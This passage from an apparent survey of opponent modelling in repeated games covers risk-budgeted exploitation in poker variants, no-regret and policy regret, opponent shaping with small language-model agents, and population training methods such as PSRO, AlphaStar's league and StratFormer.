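The all-or-nothing rule tries exploiting a suspected weakness in a tenth of the hands and switches to a full best response once its winnings are convincing. Li and Huang's method gained 6.2 times as much as this rule, and 5.8 times as much in a small version of Liar's Dice. But the rule is a weak competitor, since it often keeps losing value on trials without ever reaching a decision. A restricted response with *c* fixed at 0.5 gained nearly as much as the full method and happened to stay within the budget. The main advantage of the final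 check is that the agent knows before it plays that it is within the budget.

Li and Huang tested the guarantee against three opponents that adapt. One played a best response whenever the agent changed strategy, one made deliberate mistakes and then punished the agent for exploiting them, and one played an equilibrium strategy for 400 hands before deviating. In 36,000 hands across Leduc, Liar's Dice and a larger version of Leduc, the agent's expected loss never exceeded the calculated limit by more than 0.005 chips, the tolerance for numerical error. The deliberate mistakes cost the agent 0.009 chips per hand overall in standard Leduc, compared with 1.25 for a version without a budget. Since the limit follows from an exact calculation, the experiment mainly tests whether the program works as intended.

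The budget applies to each hand separately, so the guarantee allows a total loss of 120 chips in 800 hands. This guarantee is much weaker than the one from counting gifts, which protects the agent's total, but it lets the agent start exploiting an opponent who has given it no gifts.

The method is slow to act on small deviations. It needs about 1,000 observations to detect that an opponent takes an action 28% of the time when an equilibrium player would take it 10% of the time, but an 800-hand match provides between 40 and 155 per pool. In the main experiment, the agent earned only about 18% of what a best response to the opponents' true strategies would have earned.

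The delay was worse in the larger version of Leduc, which has ten cards in five ranks. All 12 opponents had small, widespread deviations. The agent confirmed deviations in none of them after 800 hands, in one after 2,400 and in four after 5,000. Even in the longest matches, it gained an average of 0.007 chips per hand, while a best response would have gained 0.38.

An agent can also miss large mistakes if they happen rarely. Li and Huang tested their agent in the larger game against three opponents who would each lose at least 1.3 chips per hand to a best response. The agent gained nothing from them in 800 hands, because the situation in which they made mistakes almost never arose while it played the equilibrium strategy.

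The final check took 3 milliseconds in Leduc, but it must cover the whole game tree, so it is infeasible in full Texas hold'em. *Safe adaptation in multiagent competition* (Shen and How, 2022) relies on training instead, in simulated robot contests. The agent adapts to a model that fits the opponent's observed behaviour but stays close to a varied set of previously trained opponents. To measure safety, Shen and How trained a second opponent to exploit the agent while it adapted. This can reveal weaknesses, but if the second opponent finds none, a better one still might.

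### What safety means with several opponents

A risk budget would have helped the adaptive agent for three-player Kuhn poker when its prior did not match its opponents. But the methods above measure losses relative to the value of the game, which does not exist with three players, so a designer has to choose another reference point.

One candidate is the safe value, the highest average payoff a player can guarantee. Damer and Gini use a guarantee of this kind in *Safely Using Predictions in General-Sum Normal Form Games*, where the two players' interests are not directly opposed. Their agent combines its confidence in a prediction with a safety margin, which limits how far its worst-case payoff may fall.

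The couple choosing between the opera and football show how such a margin works. The wife can guarantee herself an expected payoff of 1.2 by choosing the opera with probability 0.4. Suppose she predicts that her husband will choose the opera 80% of the time. If she accepts a worst case of 0.9, she can raise her probability to 0.55, which increases her expected payoff from 1.2 to 1.5 if the prediction is right. Always choosing the opera would raise it to 2.4, but her worst case would be 0. The worst case is unlikely, since the husband would also get nothing by avoiding her. When players' interests partly agree, guarding against a hostile opponent can therefore sacrifice payoff unnecessarily.

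With three or more players, the safe value can be so low that guaranteeing it gives little protection. In the majority vote from earlier, a fair share is 0 and the safe value is −½. A player who votes at random gets −½ on average in rounds when the other two agree, and +½ when they differ. If the other two also vote at random, an agent that counted gifts from the safe value would add an average of ½ to its balance every round. After 100 such rounds, its balance would typically let it pick 0 for the next 100, even if the others always picked 1 and it lost a point each time. It would then have lost an average of ½ a round over all 200 rounds, which still meets its guarantee.

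Jeary and Turrini suggest using the worst-case payoff of the agent's starting strategy as the reference point in multiplayer games too. This gives any starting strategy a known lower bound, but the bound may be no better than the safe value. If the agent's starting strategy is to always pick 0 in the majority vote, its worst case is −1, the lowest payoff in the game, so every strategy counts as safe.

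The worst case is also harder to compute against two opponents than against one. An agent can find the worst case against one opponent with a single best-response calculation, but with two it has to find the pair of strategies that lowers its payoff the most. That payoff contains products of the two opponents' weights, as in the search for a three-player equilibrium.

*Safe Equilibrium* (2022) instead gives the agent a separate level of trust in its model of each opponent. The agent assumes that opponent *i* follows the model with probability ε*ᵢ* and otherwise plays a best response. For example, it might trust its model of a familiar opponent 90% of the time and its model of a stranger 50% of the time. This extends the idea behind restricted Nash responses, but an opponent that best-responds now tries to maximise its own payoff, which with several players may not mean hurting the agent.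 The agent is therefore prepared for opponents who are more competent than its models suggest, but the method doesn't limit its losses to two opponents who work together against it.

A designer could also limit losses against only a chosen set of opponents, by measuring how much each new strategy could lose to them before the agent plays it. In a game as small as Kuhn poker, an agent with a short list of complete opponent strategies can calculate its payoff against every pair of them. The limit is then exact for those opponents but does not apply to any others.

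## What can be guaranteed when the opponents learn too?

*No-regret* learning algorithms, such as regret matching, guarantee that an agent's average regret shrinks towards 0 over time, whatever the other players do. The guarantee holds even if the opponents are learning too, and the agent doesn't need to know how they learn.

In a two-player zero-sum game, this guarantee combines safety with exploitation. Regret compares the learner with fixed strategies, including an equilibrium strategy, which earns at least the value of the game, so the learner's average payoff can't stay below that value. The learner also exploits lasting weaknesses. Against the 0.8/0.1/0.1 opponent in rock-paper-scissors, for example, its average approaches the 0.7 a round that always playing paper earns. But this can take many rounds. The bound for regret matching in this game is 2√3/√*T*, which still allows a shortfall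 of 0.35 a round after 100 rounds and 0.11 after 1,000.

In games with more players or partly shared interests, a no-regret learner still earns at least its safe value in the long run, but it may miss much larger gains.

### When the opponent reacts

Regret holds the opponent's moves fixed, although the opponent might have moved differently if the agent had. This can matter a lot in the repeated prisoner's dilemma. In the version used in *Searching with Opponent-Awareness* (Phan, 2021), each player gets −1 if both cooperate and −2 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 0 and the other gets −3.

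Suppose an agent plays 100 rounds against tit-for-tat, which cooperates first and then copies the agent's previous move.

| | Always defect | Always cooperate |
|---|---|---|
| Payoff | −198 | −100 |
| Best fixed action against the recorded moves | −198 | 0 |
| Regret | 0 | 100 |
| Best fixed action if tit-for-tat reacts | −100 | −100 |
| Policy regret | 98 | 0 |

The agent that always defects against tit-for-tat has no regret, because cooperating against the same recorded moves would have earned less. But if it had cooperated from the start, tit-for-tat would have cooperated too, and the agent would have earned 98 points more.

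Every no-regret algorithm has this problem. Defecting earns 1 point more than cooperating against any move, so total regret equals the number of rounds the agent cooperated. A no-regret algorithm must therefore end up defecting almost always, and it earns about −2 a round against an opponent who would have let it earn −1.

Arora, Dekel and Tewari (2012), in *Online Bandit Learning against an Adaptive Adversary*, proposed *policy regret* to correct this. In terms of payoffs, it is

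max over *y* of Σₜ *u*ₜ(*y*, …, *y*) − Σₜ *u*ₜ(*x*₁, …, *x*ₜ),

where *x*₁, …, *x*ₜ are the agent's actions up to round *t* and *u*ₜ is its payoff in that round, including the effect of the opponent's reactions. The comparison is with what the agent would really have earned by playing *y* throughout.

No algorithm can keep policy regret low against every opponent. One opponent might punish an agent forever for defecting in the first round, and another for cooperating. The agent has to make that first choice before it knows which one it faces. Arora and colleagues prove that for any algorithm, some opponent of this kind makes policy regret grow in proportion to the number of rounds.

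A guarantee is possible if the opponent reacts only to the agent's last *m* actions. The agent repeats each action for a batch of rounds and gives an ordinary no-regret algorithm only the average payoff of each batch. With batches of ten rounds against tit-for-tat, the averages are:

| Previous batch | Cooperate now | Defect now |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperated | −1.0 | −1.8 |
| Defected | −1.2 | −2.0 |

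Cooperating is now better by 0.8 in both rows, so the algorithm learns to cooperate. But it learns more slowly. If total regret grows as √*T*, total policy regret grows as *T*^(2/3), so cutting the average to a tenth takes 1,000 times as many rounds rather than 100. *Minimax-Optimal Policy Regret in Partially Observable Markov Games* (2026) extends the benchmark to games with hidden information, against opponents who react to the agent's last *m* strategies.

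### How an opponent can steer a learner

An opponent who knows that the agent is learning can exploit how it learns. In *Strategizing against No-regret Learners*, Deng, Schneider and Sivan (2019) studied how much such an opponent, whom they call the *optimizer*, can earn. They proved that the optimizer can get arbitrarily close to its *Stackelberg value* against any no-regret learner, as long as none of the learner's actions is redundant. The Stackelberg value is the most a player can earn by committing publicly to a strategy and letting the other player best-respond. It is at least as much as the player would get in any Nash equilibrium of the one-round game.

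Against some learners, the optimizer can get more. Many common no-regret algorithms are *mean-based*, meaning they nearly always choose the action with the highest total payoff so far. The following game is based on an example by Deng and colleagues, with the optimizer's payoff listed first and a small payoff set to 0.02.

| | Left | Middle | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top | 0, 0.02 | −2, −1 | −2, 0 |
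| Bottom | 0, −1 | −2, 1 | 2, 0 |

The optimizer wants to play Bottom while the learner plays Right. But if the optimizer commits to playing Bottom more than half the time, the learner's best response is Middle, and the optimizer loses 2. The optimizer's Stackelberg value is 0.

Suppose there are 1,000 rounds and the optimizer plays Top for the first 500. The learner settles on Left, whose total reaches 10. The optimizer then switches to Bottom. After ten more rounds, Left's total has fallen to 0, and the learner moves to Right. Middle would now earn the learner 1 a round, but its total is still close to −500 and doesn't catch up until the end of the match, so the learner stays on Right. The optimizer earns 2 points in each of about 490 rounds, an average of 0.98 a round over the match.

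The learner has almost no regret at the end, because it earned about 0 and no single action would have earned more. But it played Right in 490 rounds when Middle would have been better. *Swap regret* detects this because it measures how much the learner would have gained by replacing one of its actions with another every time it played that action. Deng and colleagues proved that an optimizer can't earn more than the Stackelberg value in the long run against a learner with no swap regret. The same is true against any no-regret learner if the learner has only two actions or the payoffs add up to a constant.

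A rock-paper-scissors player with a no-regret algorithm is therefore safe from lasting manipulation, although the opponent may still profit from the regret that accumulates during play. *No Coin Left Behind* (2026) analyses when an opponent who knows the player's update rule can collect this profit. *Rationality of Learning Algorithms in Repeated Normal-Form Games* (Bajaj, Das and colleagues, 2024) shows that, across general games, there is no limit to how many times more a player could earn by deviating from fictitious play or regret matching than by following it.

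The optimizer may not need to know the opponent's exact learning algorithm. *On the Power of Deception in Repeated Games* (2026) considers an opponent whose learning rule comes from a known family and reacts to counts of recent actions. It gives a method that earns at least half of the best possible payoff against that opponent, minus a term that becomes negligible over many rounds.

Avoiding swap regret does not fully protect a player. *The Economics of No-regret Learning Algorithms* (2026) notes that the protection can take effect very slowly, and that games with private information or several moves, such as poker, require stronger conditions.

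It also fails when there are several learners. *Non-manipulability and Approachability Beyond Two-Player Games* (Collina, Fullerton and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a marketplace owner who faces many sellers with pricing algorithms. Even if no seller has any swap regret, the owner may gain by changing strategy over time. The sellers randomise independently in each round, but their actions can become correlated over the match, for instance if two of them alternate between the same actions in step.

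Collina and colleagues designed algorithms that prevent this if all the learners use them. Each learner also keeps its own swap regret low if another stops using its algorithm. But the algorithms must compute a Nash equilibrium among the learners in every round, which is a PPAD-complete problem in general. They prove that any algorithms with both properties would also solve this problem, so a fast method for all games is unlikely to exist.

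### Why users may mislead their own agents

A person who relies on a learning agent can manipulate the other agents by giving their own agent false information. *How and Why to Manipulate Your Own Agent* (Kolumbus and Nisan, 2021) illustrates this with two firms that sell the same product. Each firm's agent chooses how much to produce, and the price is 1 minus the total quantity. Each unit costs either firm 1/2 to produce, but each agent has only its owner's report of that cost. In this game, no-regret agents converge to the unique equilibrium for the reported costs.

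| Reported costs | Quantities | Price | True profits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2 and 1/2 | 1/6 and 1/6 | 2/3 | 1/36 and 1/36 |
| 3/8 and 1/2 | 1/4 and 1/8 | 5/8 | 1/32 and 1/64 |
| 2/5 and 2/5 | 1/5 and 1/5 | 3/5 | 1/50 and 1/50 |

If firm 1 reports a cost of 3/8, its agent produces more than is profitable at the true cost. The other agent learns to produce less in response, and firm 1's profit rises from 1/36 to 1/32. Firm 2 then has a reason to misreport too. When neither firm can gain by changing its report, both report 2/5 and each earns 1/50, less than if both had been honest.

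Misreporting can also help both players. In another of Kolumbus and Nisan's examples, one player has an action that is better whatever the other does, and earns 2 at equilibrium. This player can raise its earnings towards 3.5 by misreporting its payoffs. If the other player then misreports too, both still earn more than with honest reports. In both examples, the false report works as a commitment, because the agent pursues the misreported payoffs and the other agents adjust to it.

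### Choosing a learning rule in advance

A designer may know the agent's own payoffs but not the opponent's. In *Pareto-Optimal Algorithms for Learning in Games*, Arunachaleswaran, Collina and Schneider (2024) suppose that the designer commits to a learning algorithm and that the opponent, who knows the algorithm, plays whatever sequence of actions earns the opponent the most. The agent can lose a lot to such an opponent. In an auction result they cite, a seller facing a bidder who uses a standard no-regret algorithm takes the entire value of what the bidder buys.

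An algorithm is *Pareto-optimal* if no other algorithm does at least as well against every possible opponent and substantially better against at least one. In some games, multiplicative weights and other popular no-regret algorithms are not Pareto-optimal, so a designer could replace them with an algorithm that does substantially better against some opponent and no worse against any. Algorithms with no swap regret are always Pareto-optimal, but so are infinitely many others, and which one is best depends on the opponent.

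The proofs replace each algorithm with its *menu*, the set of average outcomes an opponent can produce by playing against it. An outcome is how often each pair of actions occurs. A strategic opponent in effect picks its favourite outcome from the menu. All algorithms with no swap regret have the same menu, so the opponent has no reason to treat them differently.

A second paper by the same researchers, *Learning to Play Against Unknown Opponents* (2024), adds a probability distribution over the opponent's possible payoffs. If the algorithm must be no-regret, a linear program finds the best one quickly. It assigns an outcome to each type of opponent, under three conditions:

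1. The learner has no regret in any of these outcomes.
2. Each type of opponent likes its own outcome at least as much as those meant for other types.
3. Each type gets at least its Stackelberg value.

The agent steers towards the assigned outcome as long as the opponent goes along with it, and otherwise switches to an algorithm with no swap regret.

The problem is harder without the no-regret requirement. Arunachaleswaran and colleagues can approximate the best algorithm efficiently if the game is small or there are few types of opponent, but they prove that a central step is NP-hard in general. The prisoner's dilemma shows why a designer might still want to drop the requirement. A no-regret learner ends up defecting, so a payoff-maximising opponent defects too, and both get −2. If the learner instead commits to tit-for-tat, the same opponent has a reason to cooperate, and both get −1. A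 regret guarantee protects the learner against hostile opponents, but here it also prevents the learner from committing to tit-for-tat.

### Can players learn to predict each other?

Two players can both use Bayesian best response, each with beliefs about the other's strategy for the whole repeated game. Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer proved in 1993 that if each player's beliefs give some weight to the other's true strategy, the players' predictions become accurate and their play approaches an equilibrium of the repeated game. Economists call this condition a *grain of truth*. For example, a player who initially gives tit-for-tat a 1% probability will eventually predict a tit-for-tat opponent's moves correctly.

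The theorem doesn't determine which equilibrium the players reach. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, permanent defection and mutual tit-for-tat can both be equilibria, but tit-for-tat gives each player 1 more point per round. The equilibrium may also be only approximate. Levy (2014) showed in *Limits to Rational Learning* that play can remain far from every exact equilibrium.

The more serious difficulty is satisfying the grain of truth condition itself. Suppose two rock-paper-scissors players both use fictitious play. Each wrongly assumes that the other plays a fixed strategy. If they added fictitious play to the strategies they consider possible, their best response would be to anticipate a player who uses it, and their beliefs would again omit what the other is doing. Iocaine Powder's chain of candidate moves followed the same logic.

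Nachbar (2003), in *Beliefs in Repeated Games*, generalised this problem by proving that in a large class of games, no beliefs can meet three conditions together: players can learn the strategies they consider possible, those strategies include the players' own best responses, and the set of strategies is diverse. Diversity roughly means that a player who considers one strategy possible also considers others of similar complexity possible.

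In a related result from 2001, Dean Foster and Peyton Young showed that in some games, perfectly rational players who don't know each other's payoffs can't learn to predict each other, whatever learning rule they use. When a player acts on a prediction, the opponent sees the action and may then play differently, which makes the prediction wrong.

*The Possibility of Bayesian Learning in Repeated Games* (Norman, 2022) offers a partial solution. For play to converge to an equilibrium, players only need to be able to learn optimal play, not every strategy they might have faced. They can remain wrong about situations that never arise. This weaker condition can hold in many of the games covered by Nachbar's result, including coordination games.

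An impossibility remains for what Norman calls MM* games. Kang (2026), in *Reasonably reasoning AI agents avoid game-theoretic failures in zero-shot, provably*, which relies on Norman's result to argue that language-model agents approach equilibrium, gives the definition. It compares two payoffs for each player:

- what the player gets by best-responding to opponents who try to hold its payoff down
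- the most the player can be sure of getting by committing to one action to which the opponents then best-respond

A game is MM* if the second payoff is lower than the first for every player. In rock-paper-scissors, the first payoff is 0 and the second is −1, because anyone who commits to rock will face paper. For the wife in the opera and football game, the first is 1.2 and the second is 3, because her husband will join her if she commits to the opera. Rational players can therefore learn to predict each other more easily in games where being predictable helps at least one of them, and it is hardest in the games most like poker.

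### Three criteria for a learning agent

If no learning rule can do well against everyone, a designer can require different things against different opponents. Rob Powers and Yoav Shoham proposed three criteria in 2004:

- **Targeted optimality:** Against any opponent in a chosen class, the agent earns nearly as much as a best response would.
- **Compatibility:** Against a copy of itself, it earns nearly as much as in some equilibrium that no other equilibrium improves on for both players.
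- **Safety:** Against anyone else, it earns nearly its safe value.

In the opera and football game, compatibility requires two copies to average about 2 or more each, since the equilibrium in which they choose independently gives each only 1.2. Safety requires the wife to average at least about 1.2 against any husband. If the target class consists of husbands with fixed habits, she must also learn to go wherever her husband usually goes.

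These criteria combine the aims of opponent modelling and equilibrium play. Any no-regret algorithm meets the first and third in the long run if the target class contains only static opponents, because the best fixed strategy in hindsight is then a best response. Two copies of such an algorithm may still coordinate badly. If the target class includes tit-for-tat, a no-regret algorithm fails the first criterion in the prisoner's dilemma, as shown above.

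An agent can try to meet all three by working out what kind of opponent it faces, choosing a response, and returning to its safe strategy if its average payoff falls too low. But some opponents defect forever after a single defection, so testing them even once can end cooperation for good. The target class therefore has to exclude opponents who never forgive, for the same reason that policy regret is manageable only when opponents have limited memory.

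### Testing whether an opponent is static

An agent can look for three signs that an opponent is not static. One is a change in how often the opponent takes each action. Suppose an opponent plays rock 60 times in the first 100 rounds and 40 times in the next 100. A static player who randomises independently would produce a difference this large less than 1% of the time. But if the opponent plays rock 50 times in the second 100 rounds, the agent can't conclude much, because a static player would produce at least that difference about one time in six.

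Another sign is a pattern in the order of the actions. The statistical test that Ganzfried applied to human players includes a *runs test*, which counts unbroken stretches of the same action. Rock, rock, paper, paper, paper, scissors contains three runs. If an opponent cycles through rock, paper and scissors, an agent that notices the cycle can win every round from then on. Over 51 rounds, this opponent uses each action 17 times, so the frequencies are uniform. But the sequence contains 51 runs, while independent choices with the same frequencies would average 35, with a standard deviation of 3.3.

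The runs test needs only the observed frequencies, so it applies to any static mixture of actions. The other half of Ganzfried's test compares those frequencies with one particular strategy, so it would reject a static opponent who favours rock. A rejection by the full test therefore doesn't show that an opponent is adapting.

The third sign is a reaction to the agent's own moves. In the prisoner's dilemma, the agent can compare how often the opponent cooperates after the agent cooperates and after the agent defects. For tit-for-tat, the frequencies are 100% and 0%. But the agent has to try both actions to see this. If it always cooperates, tit-for-tat looks the same as an opponent that always cooperates, and the agent may wrongly conclude that it can defect without consequences.

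These tests cover only past play. An opponent can behave like a static player until the agent starts to exploit it, so the agent still needs a risk budget even against an opponent that passes them.

### Shaping what opponents learn

An agent that expects its opponent to learn can try to influence what the opponent learns, which is called *opponent shaping*. In the prisoner's dilemma, for example, a shaper might cooperate two thirds of the time if the other player cooperated in the previous round, and defect otherwise. The other player's best response is to keep cooperating, which earns ⅔ × (−1) + ⅓ × (−3) ≈ −1.67 a round, compared with −2 for always defecting. The shaper then earns ⅔ × (−1) ≈ −0.67, which is better than the −1 from mutual cooperation. Researchers call such a strategy *extortion*. It works only if the other player adapts, because if that player keeps defecting, both get −2.

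The first well-known shaping algorithm was Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness (LOLA), which Foerster and colleagues published in 2018. An ordinary learner adjusts the parameters of its strategy in the direction that raises its own payoff. In Phan's notation, simplified here for two players, LOLA changes player 1's parameters by

δ₁∇₁*V*₁ + δ₁δ₂(∇₂*V*₁)ᵀ∇₁∇₂*V*₂,

where *V*₁ and *V*₂ are the players' expected payoffs, δ₁ and δ₂ are the sizes of their learning steps, and ∇₁ and ∇₂ measure the effect of changing each player's parameters. The first term is ordinary learning. The second accounts for how player 1's strategy alters player 2's next update, and how that update affects player 1's payoff.

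Two LOLA agents can learn tit-for-tat in the repeated prisoner's dilemma, where ordinary learners usually end up defecting. But *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents* (Garcia Segura, Hailes and Musolesi, 2025) points out that LOLA must know how the opponent learns, relies on noisy estimates, and considers only the opponent's next update. Later methods let the shaping agent play through many of its opponent's updates and reward it for its total payoff.

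Garcia Segura and colleagues applied this approach to copies of a small language model, Gemma 2 2B. The ordinary learner updated its parameters after every 20-round episode. The shaper updated only after five episodes, so it could learn how its play affected the other model's training. It also received a running count of past outcomes. The table shows average payoffs per round in games played after training.

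| Game | Two ordinary learners | Shaper | Its opponent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | 1.00 each | 3.96 | 0.10 |
| Matching pennies | About 0 each | 0.99 | −0.99 |
| Chicken | 2.00 each | 2.98 | 1.01 |
| Stag hunt | 1.30 each | 3.96 | 3.96 |

In this version of the prisoner's dilemma, each player gets 1 when both defect, so the opponent would have earned ten times as much by defecting, yet it learned to cooperate. The shaper at first cooperated often enough to encourage this, then gradually stopped. In stag hunt, where two players do best by hunting a stag together but can each catch a hare alone, the shaper led both players to hunt the stag. Ordinary learners ended up hunting hares in 90% of runs.

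These gains were also large partly because the opponents were weak. Matching pennies is a two-player zero-sum game, so a no-regret learner's average loss would shrink towards 0 instead of reaching 0.99. The opponents were all ordinary learners based on one small model, and they could communicate only by choosing between two actions.

*Towards Sustainable Investment Policies Informed by Opponent Shaping* (2026) applies shaping to more than two agents using *Advantage Alignment*, which changes how an agent evaluates its own actions. An agent that has recently done better than expected gives extra weight to actions that help the others, while one that has done worse favours actions that hurt them. The resulting behaviour resembles tit-for-tat, but the method also works in complex settings where agents see only part of what is happening.

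When both players are shapers, their attempts to extort each other can lead to cooperation. Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues (2026) observed this in a 100-round prisoner's dilemma in *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference*. They first trained an agent against randomly generated strategies, and it learned to recognise its opponent's strategy and best-respond within a single match. A second agent, trained only against the first, learned to extort it. When two such extortionists then trained against each other, each pushed the other to cooperate more, both within matches and over the course of training.

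Agents also learned to cooperate without separate stages when they played half their matches against another learner and half against random strategies. They ended up defecting if they knew in advance whom they were facing, or if they trained only against another learner. Weis and colleagues conclude that the agents cooperated because they had to infer their opponents' strategies, which made them open to influence. However, they showed this in only one two-player game, with small neural networks that had trained together.

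## How are agents trained for opponents they have never met?

An agent that trains only against a current copy of itself may never learn to handle strategies that the copy no longer uses or has never used. Many designers therefore train agents against a *population*, a growing collection of different strategies. In deployment, the agent can then play a fixed strategy or use what it learned in training to adapt during a match.

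### Double oracle

McMahan and colleagues introduced the basic population method, *double oracle*, in 2003 for two-player zero-sum games with too many strategies to list. An "oracle" here is a procedure that finds a best response. Each player starts with one or more strategies, and the algorithm repeats three steps:

1. Solve the *restricted game*, in which the players may use only the strategies collected so far.
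2. For each player, find a best response to the other's equilibrium strategy, searching the full game.
3. Add these best responses to the collection, or stop if neither improves on the equilibrium from step 1.

In rock-paper-scissors, starting from rock alone, this takes three rounds:

| Round | Strategies collected | Equilibrium among them | Best response | Exploitability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
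| 1 | Rock | Rock | Paper | 1 |
| 2 | Rock, paper | Paper | Scissors | 1 |
| 3 | Rock, paper, scissors | One third each | Nothing gains | 0 |

In round 2, both players choose paper because it beats rock and draws with itself. A method that kept only the newest strategy would go from paper to scissors, then back to rock, and cycle forever. Double oracle keeps the old strategies, so by round 3 it has to balance rock, paper and scissors.

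When the algorithm stops, no player can gain by switching to any other strategy in the full game, so the result is an equilibrium. The algorithm always stops in a finite game, but it may have to collect every strategy first, as it did here. *Policy Space Response Oracles* (Bighashdel, Wang and colleagues, 2024) cites a proof that it can need exponentially many rounds in games with hidden information.

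Stopping early can also leave the agent with an exploitable strategy. In this example, exploitability stayed at 1 until the last round, and in some games it rises until then. After round 2, playing rock one third of the time and paper two thirds of the time would have reduced exploitability to 1/3, but the restricted game's equilibrium is pure paper. A later variant instead uses the least exploitable mixture of the collected strategies, so adding strategies can never make the result more exploitable.

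### Policy-space response oracles

In a large game, nobody can compute an exact best response or list the payoffs. *Policy-space response oracles* (PSRO), which Lanctot, Zambaldi and colleagues (2017) introduced in *A Unified Game-Theoretic Approach to Multiagent Reinforcement Learning*, replaces both with approximations. Each member of the population is a neural network that plays the whole game. The method works as follows:

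1. Play the members against one another and record the average payoffs in a table.
2. Use the table to choose a *target mixture*, which gives the probability of meeting each member in training.
3. Train a new network by reinforcement learning against opponents drawn from that mixture. The opponents do not learn during this step, so the new network has a stable problem to solve.
4. Add the network to the population and repeat.

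Training the networks and filling in the table both take a lot of computation. *Simulation-Free PSRO* (2026) and *Sample-Efficient Policy Space Response Oracles with Joint Experience Best Response* (2026) aim to reduce it. Hennes and colleagues produced their rock-paper-scissors programs with a version of PSRO that uses code instead of neural networks. *Evolving in the Agent Jungle via History-Informed Opponent Awareness* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) applies the idea of a population to language-model agents. These agents adopt a revised strategy only if it does better against saved versions of past opponents.

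### Choosing whom to train against

The target mixture determines what kind of agent training produces. Suppose the population contains rock and paper, and paper is newer. The last row uses the 0.8/0.1/0.1 opponent from earlier as a known field.

| Target mixture | Equivalent method | Next strategy |
|---|---|---|
| Newest member only | Iterated best response | Scissors |
| All members equally | Fictitious play | Paper |
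| Equilibrium of the table | Double oracle | Scissors |
| Known field | Best response to the field | Paper |

Training only against the field produces the most profitable strategy for that field, but also the most exploitable one in the game. A designer can balance profit against exploitability by drawing opponents from the field with probability *c* and from the population's equilibrium otherwise. Solving the restricted game under this rule approximates the restricted Nash response.

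If the equilibrium gives some members no weight, a new network trained against it never meets them and may not learn what to do in the situations they create. Lanctot and colleagues therefore set a minimum probability for every member. If the minimums total 0.4 and there are eight members, each appears in at least 5% of training games. In two-player Leduc hold'em, a total of 0.4 gave the lowest exploitability of the values they tried, while 0.1 gave the highest winnings against a fixed opponent.

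Lanctot and colleagues also compared PSRO with a neural-network version of fictitious play in Leduc. PSRO won more from fixed opponents, which included a random player and two strategies produced by CFR, but fictitious play was less exploitable in the two-player game. They suggest that the networks in PSRO's population had learned to recognise weak play and respond to it within a hand.

### Playing with strangers from other training runs

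A simple test of generalisation is to train several pairs of agents separately and then swap partners between pairs. Lanctot and colleagues did this in laser tag, where two players with a limited view move around a map and score by hitting each other with a beam. They compared ordinary independent learners with a parallel version of PSRO, which trains ten levels of agents at once, each against a mixture of agents at its own level and below. The table shows the two players' combined score per game on the first and last of three maps.

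| Map | Training | Original partner | Partner from another run | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | Independent | 30.4 | 20.0 | 34% |
| Small | Population | 28.2 | 26.6 | 6% |
| Large | Independent | 20.2 | 5.7 | 72% |
| Large | Population | 18.7 | 15.9 | 15% |

Population training lowered the score with the original partner by about 7% but prevented most of the loss with a new one. On the large map, increasing the number of levels from three to five cut the loss from 25% to 16%, but ten levels only reduced it to 15%. In two other games on similar maps, where the players had little need to respond to each other, even the independent learners lost almost nothing when they changed partners.

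These strangers were still very similar to the agents' own partners. They had trained with the same algorithm on the same map, and only the random starting point differed.

### More than two players

With three or more players, double oracle can stop before it has learned anything useful. Suppose every player in the earlier majority vote starts with "pick 0". Nobody gains by switching alone, so the algorithm stops after one iteration, even though "pick 0" loses every round against two players who pick 1.

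Lanctot and colleagues warn that when the target comes from a single equilibrium, the new strategies learn to respond only to that equilibrium. One variant uses correlated equilibria as targets because they are easier to compute than Nash equilibria, but correlated equilibria rely on a shared signal, which strangers would not have.

The table grows quickly with the number of players. With ten strategies per player, it has 100 entries for two players and a million for six. Bighashdel and colleagues propose approximating it with a separate table for each pair of players, which would need only 1,500 entries for six players. MacQueen and Wright found that this polymatrix structure fits learned play in three-player Leduc, but it would miss any payoff that depends on three players at once.

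### League training in StarCraft

The best-known population is the *league* that DeepMind used in 2019 to train AlphaStar for StarCraft II, a real-time strategy game with hidden information. The league started from networks that imitated human games and contained three kinds of agent. *Main agents* trained against themselves and against saved versions of the others, playing more games against those that often beat them. *Main exploiters* trained to beat the current main agents, and *league exploiters* looked for weaknesses in the whole league.

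An exploiter did not have to play well in general. If it found a strange attack that worked, the main agents faced it in training and learned to stop it. AlphaStar reached Grandmaster level, above 99.8% of ranked human players, and Bighashdel and colleagues count it among the successes that PSRO inspired. But a ranking measures performance against people who mostly play normally, and a determined opponent can search for weaknesses those games never reveal.

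### Learning to exploit within a match

A population can also teach an agent to adapt. If the agent meets a different opponent in each training match, it earns more by working out which one it is facing. StratFormer, which Caen and colleagues presented in April 2026, learns to do this in two-player Leduc hold'em. It uses a transformer, the kind of neural network behind language models, to process the record of the match so far. Each decision by either player adds an entry with the visible cards, the bets, and how often the opponent has folded, called and raised in five kinds of situation. The network's parameters stay fixed during a match, but its play changes as entries are added to the record.

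Caen and colleagues made the opponents by distorting an equilibrium strategy. Wherever the strategy mixes between actions, they raised or lowered the odds of some of them. For example, doubling the odds of a raise that an equilibrium player would make half the time brings it to two thirds. Training used 50 such opponents and had two phases:

1. **Modelling:** StratFormer plays the equilibrium strategy and learns to predict the opponent's next action. It makes a random move 15% of the time, so it also sees responses to moves an equilibrium player would rarely make.
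2. **Exploitation:** StratFormer plays its own strategy and learns to imitate a blend of the equilibrium strategy and the best response to the current opponent.

The weight on equilibrium play in the second phase is

λ = 0.35 × max(0, 1 − ε/0.40),

where ε is the opponent's exploitability in big blinds per hand. An opponent with ε = 0.2 gets a weight of 0.175. Against any opponent at 0.4 or above, StratFormer learns the pure best response.

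The test used six types of opponent at two strengths, none of which had appeared in training. StratFormer and the equilibrium strategy played the same deals against each opponent, in three runs of 3,000 hands. The table shows how much more StratFormer won, in big blinds per hand.

| Opponent type | Medium strength | High strength |
|---|---|---|
| Maniac (raises far too much) | +0.173 | +0.821 |
| Loose aggressive | −0.020 | +0.193 |
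| Passive | −0.058 | +0.139 |
| Nit (folds too much) | −0.021 | +0.084 |
| Tight passive | +0.071 | +0.046 |
| Over-caller | −0.171 | +0.013 |

StratFormer's average gain was 0.106, but it falls to about 0.04 without the high-strength maniac. Against the six medium-strength opponents, StratFormer gained nothing on average. A best response to each opponent would have won about 0.46 a hand on average, so StratFormer gained less than a quarter of what was available.

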